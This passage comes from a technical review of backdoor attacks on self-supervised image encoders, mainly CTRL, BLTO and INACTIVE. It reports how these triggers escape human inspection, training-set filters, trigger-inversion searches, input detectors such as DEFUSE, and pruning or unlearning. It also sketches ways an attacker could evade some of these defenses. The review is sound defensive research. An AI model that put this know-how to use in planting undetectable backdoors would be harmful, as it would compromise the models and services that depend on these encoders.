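After the first stage, the trigger moves the features toward the target, so the second stage requires smaller changes to the encoder's weights. This should make the backdoor harder to detect. A vision-language model built on the encoder then describes a triggered image as if it were the target. Liu and Zhang report an attack success rate above 99%.

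They also tried two poisoning attacks on CLIP encoders, with the same goal of reproducing a particular image's features. Poisoning raised the average similarity to the target image by at most about 0.03, for example from 0.23 to 0.26. This goal is much stricter than getting an image into the target class, so poisoning could still cause misclassification. But the result does show that changing the encoder directly gives an attacker much more precise control over the features.

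### Can people spot the triggers?

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether people could see the triggers. They took 50 ImageNet pictures and used each attack to make a triggered version of every picture. They taught five participants about backdoor triggers and the competing attacks. For each attack, the participants then saw the 50 clean and 50 triggered images in random order and labeled each one clean or triggered. The fooling rate is the share of wrong answers, and guessing would give about 50%.

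| Attack | Triggered images judged clean | Clean images judged triggered | Overall fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues' patch | 2.4% | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| BadEncoder's patch | 4.0% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| Kelvin filter | 12.8% | 10.4% | 11.6% |
| BLTO | 22.4% | 27.6% | 25.0% |
| ISSBA | 24.8% | 26.4% | 25.6% |
| CTRL | 31.2% | 27.2% | 29.2% |
| INACTIVE | 50.6% | 48.4% | 49.5% |

Participants did no better than guessing at recognizing INACTIVE's triggered images, though Zhang and colleagues concede that people can still detect slight color changes in some of them. With the supposedly invisible poisoning triggers, people recognized 69% of CTRL's triggered images and 78% of BLTO's.

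The study is small. Five people judging 50 images give 250 answers, so each rate in the first two columns should be a multiple of 0.4%, but 50.6% and 7.4% are not. The strength of CTRL's trigger is also unclear, because the default ripple nearly vanishes in 224-pixel images. The researchers may have used smaller images or adapted the trigger.

The participants also had an easier task than someone checking a real training set. They knew what to look for, half the images carried a trigger, and the set included the original of every triggered image. In a CIFAR-10 training set with 500 poisoned images, an inspector with the participants' error rates on CTRL would find 344 of them but also flag about 13,500 clean images, so only one flagged image in 40 would be poisoned. Even if a trained observer can see CTRL's trigger, the poisoned images can therefore still be hard to remove by inspection.

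## Can invisible poisons be filtered out of the training set?

A victim can filter out most of CTRL's poisons, but only with a method that suits the trigger. Filters designed for supervised learning caught few of them, while a filter that looks for unusually dense groups of features caught nearly all. Disturbing the fine detail of every training image also stopped triggers like CTRL's, without having to find the poisons. There is much less evidence on BLTO, and it comes mainly from one test by the attack's own designers, in which the filter failed.

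### What a filter can measure

A filter can check labeled data one class at a time for images that don't belong. Without labels, it has to rely on the pixels, the features an encoder computes for each image, or how each image's loss changes during training.

A trigger that people can't see may still stand out in an image's frequency spectrum. One wave of CTRL's ripple changes a color channel by about 1.6 levels out of 255 at a typical pixel, but in the frequency domain the whole change sits in a single coefficient, which rises by 50. Natural images have little strength at the highest frequencies because neighboring pixels usually have similar colors, so a program may easily detect this rise.

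A filter's detection rate is the share of poisons it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean images it flags. Flagging images at random gives equal rates, so a useful filter needs a detection rate well above its false positive rate. When poisons are rare, false positives can far outnumber them. In a CIFAR-10 training set with 500 poisons, a filter with a 10% false positive rate would remove 4,950 clean images.

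### Looking for a separate cluster

Activation clustering assumes that the poisons in the target class form their own cluster in feature space. It splits each class into two clusters and calculates a silhouette score, which is higher when the two are well separated. The class with the highest score is the suspected target, and the filter treats its smaller cluster as the poisons.

This method needs labels, so Li and colleagues supplied them when testing it on CTRL with SimCLR and CIFAR-10. The target class scored lower than some clean classes, so the filter did not identify the right class. Contrastive training had placed the poisons among the clean images of the target class. The method also assumes that the attacker poisons less than half of the class. This assumption is false in the experiments on 100-class datasets where every target-class image carries the trigger.

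SCAn, a more elaborate filter, separates each image's features into a part typical of its class and a part specific to the image, then checks whether a class looks like a mixture of two groups. It detected 28% of CTRL's triggered images at a false positive rate of 0.5%, and allowing a rate of up to 2% did not improve detection. When Li and colleagues used the same ripple to attack a supervised classifier, SCAn detected 63% to 68% of the triggered images.

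They ran this test on equal numbers of clean and triggered images, which is easier than finding 500 poisons among 50,000 images. Even if the 28% rate held in a real training set, 360 of the 500 poisons would remain. CTRL reached an ASR of about 50% with 250 poisons.

### Looking for a dense cluster

In a later paper, Li and colleagues proposed a filter based on a different property of the features. Triggered images lie unusually close together, even when they overlap with the target class. The filter works as follows:

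1. Train an encoder on the suspect data.
2. Compute the features of every training image.
3. Find the densest clusters and remove the images in them.
4. Train a new encoder on the remaining images.

The test used SimCLR on CIFAR-10. DBSCAN, the clustering program, finds images that have at least a minimum number of neighbors within a fixed distance. The table shows the results for two settings of that minimum.

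| Poisoning rate | Minimum neighbors | Poisons removed | Clean images removed | Poisons left | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 96.6% | 10.2% | 17 | 13.3% |
| 1% | 100 | 80.1% | 0.4% | about 100 | 43.8% |
| 5% | 30 | 98.8% | 9.8% | 30 | 19.9% |
| 5% | 100 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 55 | 59.8% |

With the lower setting, the filter nearly eliminated the backdoor at a poisoning rate of 1%, and the new encoder's clean accuracy was 80.1%, compared with 82.1% for the poisoned encoder. The higher setting kept almost all the clean images but left a working backdoor. A victim who doesn't know how many images are poisoned would have trouble choosing between the two settings.

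The last row also shows that a high detection rate does not guarantee safety. Only 55 poisons remained, yet the ASR was 59.8%. In the original CTRL experiments, 50 poisons produced an ASR of only about 24%. The attack was stronger overall in the later paper, which may explain part of the difference. The filter may also miss the most harmful poisons, since those outside the dense cluster could be closest to clean images of the target class.

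Another clustering program, OPTICS, did better, removing 99.6% of the poisons and no clean images at a poisoning rate of 1%. But it took 1.5 hours, while DBSCAN took about 10 seconds. Even if the time grew only in proportion to the number of images, OPTICS would need more than three years on the same machine to filter the 940 million Instagram images that He and colleagues used to train MoCo.

Li and colleagues did not test the filter on an optimized trigger. The filter might also catch BLTO's poisons, since Sun and colleagues found that these poisons' features were less spread out than those of CTRL's. Another problem is that web collections contain many near-duplicate photographs, which would also form dense clusters.

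Attackers can also try to evade this kind of filter. Dai and colleagues describe an attack that hides poisoned images from clustering-based defenses by making their features follow the same distribution as those of clean images. This would be harder for an attacker who only poisons the data than for one who controls training, because the victim's encoder determines the features.

### Looking at how images respond to training

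Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) assumes that a network learns poisoned images faster than clean ones. It flags the images whose loss falls quickly early in training, then trains the network to unlearn them. Li and colleagues compared ABL's detection rates for the same frequency trigger in supervised and contrastive learning.

| Share of training set flagged | Poisons caught, supervised | Poisons caught, contrastive |
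|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.8% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 99.4% | 39.6% |
| 10% | 99.8% | 56.0% |
| 20% | 99.8% | 63.6% |

They conclude that ABL is ineffective against contrastive attacks. It is ineffective as a practical defense, since flagging a fifth of the dataset still misses 182 of the 500 poisons. But the loss does help somewhat in finding poisons. When ABL flagged 5% of the images, it caught nearly eight times as many poisons as random flagging would. The poisons are rarely the very first images the model learns, but it learns many of them soon after.

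ASSET alternates between lowering and raising a loss to make the model respond differently to clean and poisoned images, rather than relying on a difference to appear on its own. Sun and colleagues tried it on a CIFAR-10 training set with 501 BLTO poisons. It caught 27 of the poisons (5.4%) and flagged about 15,900 of the clean images (32.2%).

This is much worse than chance, since flagging 32% of the images at random would have caught about 161 poisons. ASSET therefore seems to have treated BLTO's poisons as more normal than ordinary images. That might be a real effect of the trigger, or the filter might have been badly configured for this dataset. Sun and colleagues used the public code, but they had little reason to tune a defense against their own attack.

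The second figure, 32.2%, is also uncertain. It is described as a false positive rate in the text but labeled "FDR" in the table, which usually means false discovery rate, the share of flagged images that are clean. If so, ASSET flagged only about 40 images, 13 of them clean, so it would have been fairly precise but missed almost all the poisons. Under either reading, 474 poisons remained.

Zhang and colleagues also tested ASSET on INACTIVE and report a 7.1% detection rate and a 1.8% false positive rate. They describe the dataset as 100% poisoned, but if every image carried the trigger, ASSET had no clean images to separate from the poisons, and a false positive rate could not be calculated. They may have meant that they poisoned the whole target class. Either way, INACTIVE's attacker alters the encoder directly, so the victim has no poisoned training set to filter. The test shows at most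 that ASSET fails to detect most images with this trigger.

### Looking for a patch

PatchSearch, which Zhou and colleagues cite as a defense for self-supervised pretraining, was designed to detect visible patches. It assumes that the trigger occupies a small area and still works when moved to another picture. The filter cuts out the part of each training image that most affects the encoder's output and pastes it onto other images. If many of those images then move to the same cluster, the original image is probably poisoned.

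A trigger that covers the whole image doesn't fit this assumption. Suppose the filter cuts a 10-pixel square from a CIFAR-10 image with CTRL's ripple and pastes it onto another image. The square would contain little more than two repeats of the coarser wave and cover about a tenth of the new image, leaving the rest without a ripple. BLTO's pattern also varies from image to image, so a piece made for one may not work on another. PatchSearch would therefore probably miss both triggers, although only a direct test could confirm this.

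### Looking for traces in the frequencies

A filter can also examine the images directly, without using the encoder. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) found in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* that many triggers designed for supervised learning, including some that people can't see, leave strong traces at high frequencies. Patches have sharp edges, blending two unrelated pictures makes neighboring pixels less alike, and image-generating networks often leave high-frequency traces when they enlarge an image.

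One detector is a classifier trained on DCT coefficients to distinguish clean images from copies altered with random blocks, noise, shadows or blends. Training it requires no class labels or knowledge of the trigger, but it does require images known to be clean.

The average detection rate was 98.5%. For one faint trigger on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 99.99% of the triggered images, while a detector trained on the pixels caught only 56%. The reported accuracies imply a false positive rate of about 2.3% on CIFAR-10. At that rate, filtering a training set with 500 poisons would also remove around 1,100 clean images.

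The detector was less accurate on images unlike those it was trained on. When Zeng and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 and applied it to traffic signs, it still caught nearly every triggered image, but the results imply that it also flagged about 63% of the clean ones. Tuning it for the new dataset reduced that share to about 17%. Filtering a varied web collection would therefore require a similarly varied set of trusted images.

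This study did not include CTRL, which came later. One of CTRL's two waves has the highest frequency an image can contain, so a detector should find it easily. The detector would have to examine color, because the wave disappears in grayscale.

Coarser triggers would be harder to find this way. The stripes that Yue and colleagues added to their poisons have much lower frequencies, where natural images also have strong signals. Zeng and colleagues designed smooth triggers without high-frequency traces. Smoothing an existing trigger made the attack too weak, so they had to optimize the pattern. A detector tuned on strong smooth triggers could recognize weaker ones it had not seen. It is hard to predict whether a detector would catch BLTO. Its resistance to blur suggests that the useful part of the pattern is coarse, but its generator might still leave fine traces.

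### Cleaning every image

A victim can also try to destroy the trigger without finding the poisons. Li and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the training images. CTRL's ASR stayed high with noise of up to 16/255. At 25/255, ASR fell to 16% and clean accuracy dropped by 2.1 percentage points.

The DCT helps explain why a ripple at most 5 levels high in each color channel can survive noise with a standard deviation of 16 levels. Noise that is independent at every pixel spreads evenly over all the coefficients, while each wave of the ripple is concentrated in one. The noise adds only about 10 to a typical coefficient in the color channels, compared with the trigger's 50. Noise with a standard deviation of 25 levels adds about 16.

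The trigger is still about three times as strong as the noise at that point, so masking may not fully explain why the attack fails. The noise may also train the encoder to rely less on fine detail, as blur seems to do. Li and colleagues point out that a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell how much noise is enough. Against CTRL, adding blur to the augmentations is simpler.

*Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* (Lee, Kao and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called UPure. It converts each unlabeled image to DCT coefficients, adds noise only to those at high frequencies, where it should harm the picture least, and converts the image back. The resulting images had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 45 dB, so the cleaning is nearly invisible. Setting the high frequencies to zero, or copying them from another image, changed the pictures more and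 gave lower clean accuracy.

Lee and colleagues tested UPure on CIFAR-10 against an invisible frequency trigger of the kind used by FTrojan and CTRL. UPure reduced the attack success rate from 91.2% to 0% and clean accuracy from 94.4% to 92.9%. This evidence is useful because it comes from a group developing a defense, although that group also had an interest in a good result.

An ASR of exactly zero is suspiciously low. A classifier with 92.9% accuracy gets about 7% of images wrong. If these errors were spread evenly over the wrong classes, about 70 of the 9,000 images from other classes would land in the target class by accident. Their absence suggests that the trigger still affects the classifier, perhaps by pushing images away from the target class, so it may still do harm even though the attack fails.

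The experiments also used semi-supervised learning, in which a classifier trains on a few labeled images and guesses the labels of many unlabeled ones. These guesses can tie a trigger to a class in a way that self-supervised learning cannot. CTRL should be no harder to disrupt in self-supervised learning, where it already fails when the victim uses blur, but the experiments didn't test this. UPure also didn't always succeed in semi-supervised learning. With the ReMixMatch training method, a visible repeating trigger kept an ASR of 29.6% on CIFAR-10.

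The choice of frequencies also limits the defense. In one analysis, Lee and colleagues disturb a 16-by-16 block in the high-frequency corner of the 32-by-32 grid of coefficients. This block includes CTRL's wave at frequency 31, but the wave at frequency 15 falls one step outside it, and the coarse stripes of Yue and colleagues are farther out. Disturbing lower frequencies would disrupt more triggers but damage more of the picture. BLTO's trigger, which survives blur, would probably survive UPure as well.

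### Filters that need captions

More recent filters often use the text that accompanies an image. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) looks for examples whose images and captions have different neighbors, or whose captions repeat an unusual phrase. Over 19 attack configurations, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean examples.

Two of the 19 attacks, CorruptEncoder and PoisonedEncoder, poison only images. To test them, the researchers paired every image with a prompt containing its class name, which supplies the label that an unlabeled dataset lacks. TraceGuard removed all the poisons in both cases. But CorruptEncoder's attack success rate (ASR) was only 0.02% before filtering, so the attack was already failing. PoisonedEncoder's ASR fell from 100% to 0%, and clean accuracy dropped by 1.3 points.

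This success probably would not extend to CTRL or BLTO, which were not among the 19 attacks. PoisonedEncoder combines different pictures in one image, so the image may not match its prompt. But a CTRL poison is an ordinary photograph of a truck, which the prompt "truck" describes correctly. Thousands of clean images share that prompt, so it is not suspicious either.

TraceGuard also has trouble when poisons are rare. Against BadCLIP++, an attack on models trained on images and captions, it missed the poisons at all four tested poisoning rates below 5%. CTRL and BLTO typically use a rate of 1%. On datasets with no poisons, TraceGuard still removed between 5% and 20% of the examples.

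## Can the finished encoder or its inputs be checked instead?

Someone who downloads an encoder has no training set to filter, and filtering may leave enough poisoned images to plant a backdoor. In either case, a defender can still search the finished encoder for a trigger or check each image before classifying it. Searches of the encoder have missed CTRL, BLTO and INACTIVE. Input checks have had mixed results, the best of them from the detector introduced in *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026). It caught 76% of CTRL's triggered images and 87% of BLTO's, but probably also flagged about a fifth of the clean images.

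### Searching the encoder for a trigger

Trigger inversion works backward from a finished model to a trigger that would activate its backdoor. DECREE does this for encoders and needs no class names:

1. Take a set of clean images x, a pattern p, and a mask m that holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel.
2. Put the pattern on every image: x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the picture, and where it is 0, the picture stays.
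3. Adjust the mask and the pattern until the encoder gives all the altered images nearly the same features, while keeping the sum of the mask's values as small as possible.
4. Divide that sum by the largest value it could have. A result below 0.1 means that the encoder probably has a backdoor.

The threshold is necessary because a pattern that completely covers every image makes even a clean encoder give them all the same features. A small patch should do this only in a backdoored encoder. For a 32-by-32-pixel image, a result of 0.1 corresponds to about 102 fully covered pixels, roughly a 10-by-10 patch.

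Neural Cleanse is an older method for classifiers. It runs a similar search once for each class, looking for the smallest mask that sends all images to that class. It then asks whether one class needs an unusually small mask. If s is the size of that class's mask, its anomaly index is

|s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median is taken over the mask sizes of all classes, and MAD is the median distance from it. Suppose the median is 100 pixels and the MAD is 10. A class that needs only 15 pixels has an index of 85 / 14.8 = 5.7. An index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor, so any mask smaller than about 70 pixels would be flagged.

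To use Neural Cleanse on an encoder, the tester first has to build a downstream classifier on it. SSL-Cleanse avoids this step by grouping unlabeled images into clusters and treating each cluster as a class.

| Backdoor | Neural Cleanse (alarm above 2) | SSL-Cleanse (alarm above 2) | DECREE (alarm below 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 0.72 | – | – |
| BLTO | 1.34 | 1.56 | Above 0.1 |
| INACTIVE | 0.88 to 1.61 | – | 0.15 to 0.39 |
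| BadEncoder's visible patch | 0.70 to 1.18 | – | – |

None of these results would have counted as a detection. The attacks' designers ran the tests in the first three rows: Li and colleagues for CTRL, Sun and colleagues for BLTO, and Zhang and colleagues for INACTIVE. The BadEncoder figures come from *TrojanDec* (Liu, Wang and Jia, 2025), a defense paper.

Neural Cleanse looks for small patches, yet it missed the one in the last row, so its failure on CTRL, BLTO and INACTIVE may have little to do with their triggers being invisible. The SSL-Cleanse figure has a similar weakness. The method's code was not public, so Sun and colleagues wrote their own version, and they do not report whether it could find a visible patch.

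### Why a faint, image-wide pattern is hard to find

Zhang and colleagues attribute DECREE's failure to its assumption that the trigger is a visible patch. An opaque mask that reproduced an image-wide trigger would have to cover every pixel, so its score would be close to 1, about ten times the threshold. If the search penalizes large masks, the penalty would steer it away from this solution.

This explanation is incomplete, because the mask can also hold fractions. A value of 0.063 at every pixel is enough to move a mid-gray pixel by 8 levels, BLTO's limit, since 0.063 × 127 ≈ 8. Such a mask covers the whole image but would score only 0.063, which is below DECREE's threshold, so a faint image-wide pattern is small enough for the search to accept. The difficulty is more likely in finding the pattern, because a thousand or more pixels must change together in the right way before the features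 move very far.

Trigger inversion faces a further obstacle with BLTO and INACTIVE. It looks for a single pattern that works on all images, but their generators make a different pattern for each image, as Zhang and colleagues also point out in their test of Neural Cleanse. CTRL's ripple is the same in every image, so it should be the easiest of the three triggers to recover. An inversion method that searched over frequencies instead of pixels would need to find only two waves in each color channel, but none of these papers tests one.

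Another way to check an encoder is MNTD, which trains a classifier on many clean and backdoored models, then applies it to the suspect one. Li and colleagues considered it impractical for SSL because it can require training 4,096 models. When Liu and colleagues tried it on BadEncoder, its accuracy was between 51% and 56%, barely better than guessing.

### Looking for unusual features

Input checks have an advantage over training-set filters because, once the encoder is in use, a downstream classifier supplies the classes that unlabeled training data lacks. But they must work on every image, since each triggered image they miss is a successful attack.

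SCAn can also check inputs, but it caught only 28% of CTRL's triggered images. When Li and colleagues tested it on two supervised classifiers at the same false positive rate, it caught 97% of images with a visible 5-by-5 patch and 63% of those with CTRL's ripple. Detection therefore fell 34 points when the ripple replaced the patch, and another 35 when contrastive training replaced supervised training. The second drop is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that contrastive training mixes triggered images with clean images of the target class.

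Beatrix examines how the values in an image's feature vector vary together, and flags the image if the pattern differs too much from that of clean images. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 500 clean and 500 triggered images for each of two encoders:

| Encoder trained on | BadEncoder's images caught | INACTIVE's images caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 499 of 500 | 0 of 500 | 24 of 500 |
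| STL-10 | 458 of 500 | 5 of 500 | 24 of 500 |

Beatrix did worse than random guessing against INACTIVE, though Zhang and colleagues liken the two. Flagging 4.8% of the images at random would have caught about 24 triggered ones, more than Beatrix did. Beatrix evidently scored INACTIVE's images as more normal than clean images, which is plausible because INACTIVE's stealth loss rewards features like those of clean images.

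A poisoner can't adjust the victim's encoder as INACTIVE's attacker does, so the result is weak evidence about CTRL or BLTO, which Zhang and colleagues did not test against Beatrix. Beatrix also needs clean images for comparison, and in Liu and colleagues' experiments it needed about 30 to match their own detector.

STRIP, another input check, blends the suspect image with other images and measures how much the classifier's predictions vary. A strong patch trigger survives the blending, so the prediction stays the same, whereas predictions for a clean image vary. INACTIVE's trigger is too faint to survive, so predictions for images containing it varied about as much as those for clean images, and STRIP could not distinguish the two.

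### Covering part of the image

TrojanDec, a detector by Liu and colleagues, needs no clean images and no access to the encoder's weights. It covers a 15-by-15-pixel square of the suspect image with random colors, moves the square one pixel at a time, and runs the encoder on each covered version to get its features. A 32-by-32-pixel image has 18 × 18 = 324 covered versions.

The detector then measures how similar each version's features are to those of the uncovered image. If the image carries a patch trigger, the similarities fall into two groups, because squares that hide enough of the patch keep the backdoor from activating and change the features sharply, while the others change them little. A clean image produces only one group. A statistical test checks whether one group or two fits the similarities better. If two fit better, a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise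 step by step, repaints the suspicious area.

Against BadEncoder's patch, TrojanDec missed at most 1.1% of triggered images and flagged at most 1.0% of clean ones. It also worked on encoders with poisoned training data, missing no triggered images and flagging 2.3% of clean ones under Saha and colleagues' visible patch attack.

Liu and colleagues also tested TrojanDec against attackers who know about the defense. When the patch was 16 pixels wide, larger than the covering square, TrojanDec missed only 1.0% to 4.4% of triggered images, because hiding even a quarter of the patch was often enough to detect it. When the patch appeared at random positions, TrojanDec missed 0.7% to 3.1%.

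These attackers still used patches, and Liu and colleagues state that TrojanDec assumes a patch trigger. They did not test it on CTRL, BLTO or INACTIVE, and it would probably miss all three. The square covers 22% of the image, so it hides about 22% of an image-wide pattern wherever it lies. The encoder should then respond to all 324 versions in much the same way, whether or not the backdoor still works, and the versions should form a single group like those of a clean image.

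The closest test used a blended trigger that covers the whole image. Liu and colleagues describe this attack as unsuccessful on encoders and report no detection rate for it. But their table lists an attack success rate of 100% on EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset, with a loss of only 2.4 points in clean accuracy. Testing detection on that encoder would have shown whether TrojanDec works on triggers other than patches.

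### Rebuilding the image from its features

A successful trigger, whatever its size or shape, creates a mismatch between a picture and its features. For example, a picture of a frog gets the features of a truck. DeDe (2025) and DEFUSE look for this mismatch by turning the features back into a picture.

DeDe trains a decoder to rebuild an image from the suspect encoder's features and partial information about the image from a masked autoencoder, a network that fills in hidden parts of pictures. DeDe flags the image if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original, pixel by pixel. Chen and colleagues found that the decoder can rely on the partial image and ignore the features. In their test on 32-pixel traffic signs, smaller trigger patches left more of the picture intact and were harder to detect, although the attack still worked. A faint trigger leaves almost the whole picture intact,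 so it should be even harder to detect.

DEFUSE gives its generator only the features:

1. Take SDXL, a diffusion model that normally makes pictures from text, and retrain a small part of it to make pictures from the suspect encoder's features instead.
2. For each new image, compute its features and generate a picture from them.
3. Pass the original and the generated picture through a second, trusted encoder, DINOv2, and measure the cosine similarity of the two results.
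4. Flag the image if the similarity is below 0.1.

Comparing the pictures in DINOv2's feature space matters because the generated frog may face another way or sit on another leaf. For CTRL, this comparison had an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.61 for comparing pixels. AUROC is the probability that a random triggered image gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

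Chen and colleagues tested both detectors on several attacks. They report precision, the share of flagged images that carry a trigger, instead of false positive rates. If the test used equal numbers of clean and triggered images, as the chance-level scores of about 0.5 suggest, the false positive rate is

detection rate × (1 − precision) / precision

For DEFUSE on BLTO, this gives 0.868 × 0.186 / 0.814, or about 20%.

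| Attack | DeDe: triggered caught | DeDe: clean flagged | DEFUSE: triggered caught | DEFUSE: clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues' patch | 71% | about 67% | 85% | about 20% |
| BadEncoder | 69% | about 44% | 93% | about 17% |
| CTRL | 96% | about 94% | 76% | about 23% |
| BLTO | 51% | about 47% | 87% | about 20% |

DeDe was almost useless against the two invisible poisoning attacks because it flagged clean images nearly as often as triggered ones. But the test used images of 224 by 224 pixels, while DeDe was developed on images of 64 by 64, and Chen and colleagues attribute the poor result to the larger size. A fair comparison would also test DeDe at 64 by 64.

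DEFUSE's results are the best evidence so far that a defender can detect these triggers in use without knowing what they look like. DEFUSE may also have an advantage against BLTO, whose trigger can fool clean encoders, because it checks for a mismatch between picture and features, whatever the cause. It would fail only if the trigger also fooled DINOv2, and the 87% detection rate suggests this was uncommon.

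The tests do not closely match the attacks' original settings. Chen and colleagues planted CTRL's backdoor in CLIP rather than in an encoder trained on images alone. The ASR was 64%, so some of the triggered images that DEFUSE missed were probably harmless. They tested BLTO on a SimSiam encoder trained on ImageNet-100 with 650 poisons, and the ASR was 87%. An earlier study by members of the same team had measured 32% with the same SSL method and number of poisons. Chen and colleagues do not explain the difference.

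False alarms are a larger problem. If one input in 100 carried BLTO's trigger, only about one flagged image in 24 would be a real attack. The detector gives low similarity scores to crowded scenes, pictures with text and objects that are hard to name, so it would probably raise more false alarms on varied web images. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks, and the best threshold differed between datasets. DEFUSE also runs a large image generator for about 20 steps on every input, which is a lot of computation for a busy service.

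### An attacker who knows about DEFUSE

Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who has full access to the detector. The attacker adds a second perturbation, of up to 16/255, that makes the generated picture resemble the original in DINOv2's feature space. This lowered the AUROC to 0.78, but it rose to 0.90 when the defender added random noise to the images.

The test used 50 images, apparently with a visible patch on CLIP and not with CTRL or BLTO. The attacker also had no chance to adapt to the added noise. On the other hand, Chen and colleagues do not report whether the altered images still reached the target class. If the perturbation worked by moving the features back toward the true class, it would have disabled the backdoor as well as hiding it.

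An attacker might evade DEFUSE by training BLTO's generator against DINOv2 as well as the surrogate encoder, so that both networks encode the triggered frog as a truck. The generated truck would then match the original in DINOv2's feature space, and DEFUSE would not detect the trigger. Chen and colleagues did not test this attack. A defender could make it harder by keeping secret which encoder they trust, although perturbations that fool one network often fool others.

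## Does the backdoor survive downstream training and attempts to remove it?

CTRL's backdoor survived a brief retraining of the whole model, but two removal methods nearly eliminated it with a few thousand clean images. BLTO's trigger still worked after pruning, distillation and adversarial unlearning. This is probably due in part to the trigger also affecting clean encoders, so it would still have some effect even if the victim removed the backdoor completely.

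### Why a frozen encoder passes the backdoor on

A linear classifier on a frozen encoder gives each class c the score

s_c = w_c · f(x) + b_c

where w_c and b_c are the numbers it learned for that class. If the features of a triggered frog differ from those of a truck by a vector d, no score can differ by more than ‖w_c‖ ‖d‖. Suppose each w_c has length 5 and d has length 0.1. Each score then differs by at most 0.5. If "truck" leads every other class by 2 points on the real truck, it also wins on the triggered frog.

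Full fine-tuning changes f itself, so it could move the two vectors apart. But the victim's labeled pictures carry no trigger, so the fine-tuning loss doesn't depend on whether the backdoor works. The backdoor weakens only if changes made for other reasons happen to disturb it.

Li and colleagues concluded that a contrastive encoder learns the backdoor and its normal task together. If so, fine-tuning may preserve the weights that the trigger relies on, because ordinary classification also depends on them.

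### CTRL after fine-tuning

Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of downstream training for CTRL, using SimCLR encoders and CIFAR-10.

| Trigger strength | Part trained | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Classifier only | 80.6% | 67.3% |
| 50 | Whole model | 84.4% | 65.1% |
| 100 | Classifier only | 81.1% | 86.3% |
| 100 | Whole model | 84.5% | 71.7% |

Most of the backdoor survived fine-tuning. They call the effect modest, citing the 2-point gap at strength 50, but the gap was almost 15 points at strength 100, their default for test images. Some of that gap could be chance, since two of their experiments at strength 50 differed by 31 points.

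The fine-tuning may have been very short, however. By default, Li and colleagues trained the classifier for 20 passes over 500 labeled images in batches of up to 512, which amounts to 20 updates. They list no separate schedule for fine-tuning the whole model. A victim who fine-tuned on all 50,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images with the same batch size and number of passes would make 1,960 updates.

The higher clean accuracy shows that fine-tuning changed the encoder, but the gain is slightly inflated because Li and colleagues took the 500 labeled images from the test set and then measured accuracy on the full test set. Memorizing those images could add up to about 1 point.

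### More labels can help the attacker

In Li and colleagues' tests, CTRL's ASR rose and varied less between runs as the number of labeled images grew. With 50 labels per class, the ASR for SimSiam was steady at around 75%.

Their explanation is that the encoder places triggered images among those of the target class in feature space, but a classifier trained on only a few labeled trucks may draw its boundary through that region. Some triggered images then fall on the wrong side. With more labeled trucks, the classifier is more likely to assign the whole region to "truck", including the triggered images.

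This explanation assumes that the encoder's features stay fixed. In full fine-tuning, a larger labeled set usually also means more updates to the encoder, which could weaken the backdoor.

There is less evidence on fine-tuning for BLTO. Sun and colleagues mostly used a nearest-neighbor classifier, so their high success rates don't show whether the trigger would survive fine-tuning.

### Decay during pretraining

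A backdoor can also weaken before the victim builds any classifier. Chen, Gui and colleagues tracked the ASR of CorruptEncoder, a visible patch attack, while training encoders on ImageNet-100. With both MoCo v2 and BYOL, the ASR reached 60% to 80% within the first 50 to 100 passes through the data, then often declined. In their main comparison, after 300 passes, the ASR was 55.1% for MoCo v2 and 20.4% for BYOL. They saw a similar decline with CTRL on CIFAR-10.

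Uniformity, the cause they suggest, may not be the whole explanation. BYOL had the lower final rate, yet its loss has no term that pushes images apart. Another possible cause is that the encoder keeps getting better at recognizing the original picture, which the trigger has to override.

In Li and colleagues' longer CTRL runs, the attack success rate (ASR) dropped in only a few cases, and only slightly. They attributed the drops to random augmentation. With BYOL, the ASR dipped and then stayed above 80%. Longer training is therefore not a dependable defense. A victim also can't tell when to stop, because measuring the ASR requires the trigger.

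### Pruning, unlearning and distillation

Sun and colleagues tried three ways of removing BLTO's backdoor from a CIFAR-10 encoder.

**Pruning** removes parts of the network that seem to serve the backdoor. They used CLP, which needs no data. It estimates from the weights how strongly each channel, a group of neurons that detects one pattern, can amplify a change in its input. It then removes channels whose estimate is more than u standard deviations above their layer's average. A lower u removes more channels and usually reduces accuracy more.

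**Adversarial unlearning** trains the model to resist the most harmful perturbation that the defender can find. The method, I-BAU, solves

minimize over θ: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of (1/n) Σ L( h_θ(x_i + δ), y_i )

Here h is the encoder and classifier together, L is the classification loss, and C limits the size of the perturbation δ. The inner problem finds a single δ that causes as many errors as possible across the clean images x_i. The outer problem trains the model to give those altered images their correct labels y_i. If δ resembles the trigger, the model learns to ignore the trigger.

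**Distillation** trains a new encoder, the student, to imitate the suspect encoder, the teacher, using only clean images. The student should therefore learn the teacher's normal behavior without the backdoor.

| Treatment of BLTO's encoder | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 90.3% |
| Pruning | 85.1% | 87.6% |
| Distillation | 89.5% | 81.1% |
| Adversarial unlearning | 80.3% | 56.9% |

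The pruning result is for u = 4. Sun and colleagues also tried other values, and the ASR stayed high at most settings that kept clean accuracy above 80%. If the trigger acts through the same channels as real truck features, pruning can't remove the backdoor without damaging those features.

Adversarial unlearning (I-BAU) worked best, but it lowered accuracy by almost 11 points, and the trigger still succeeded more than half the time. One reason may be that I-BAU searches for a single perturbation, while BLTO's generator makes a different one for each image.

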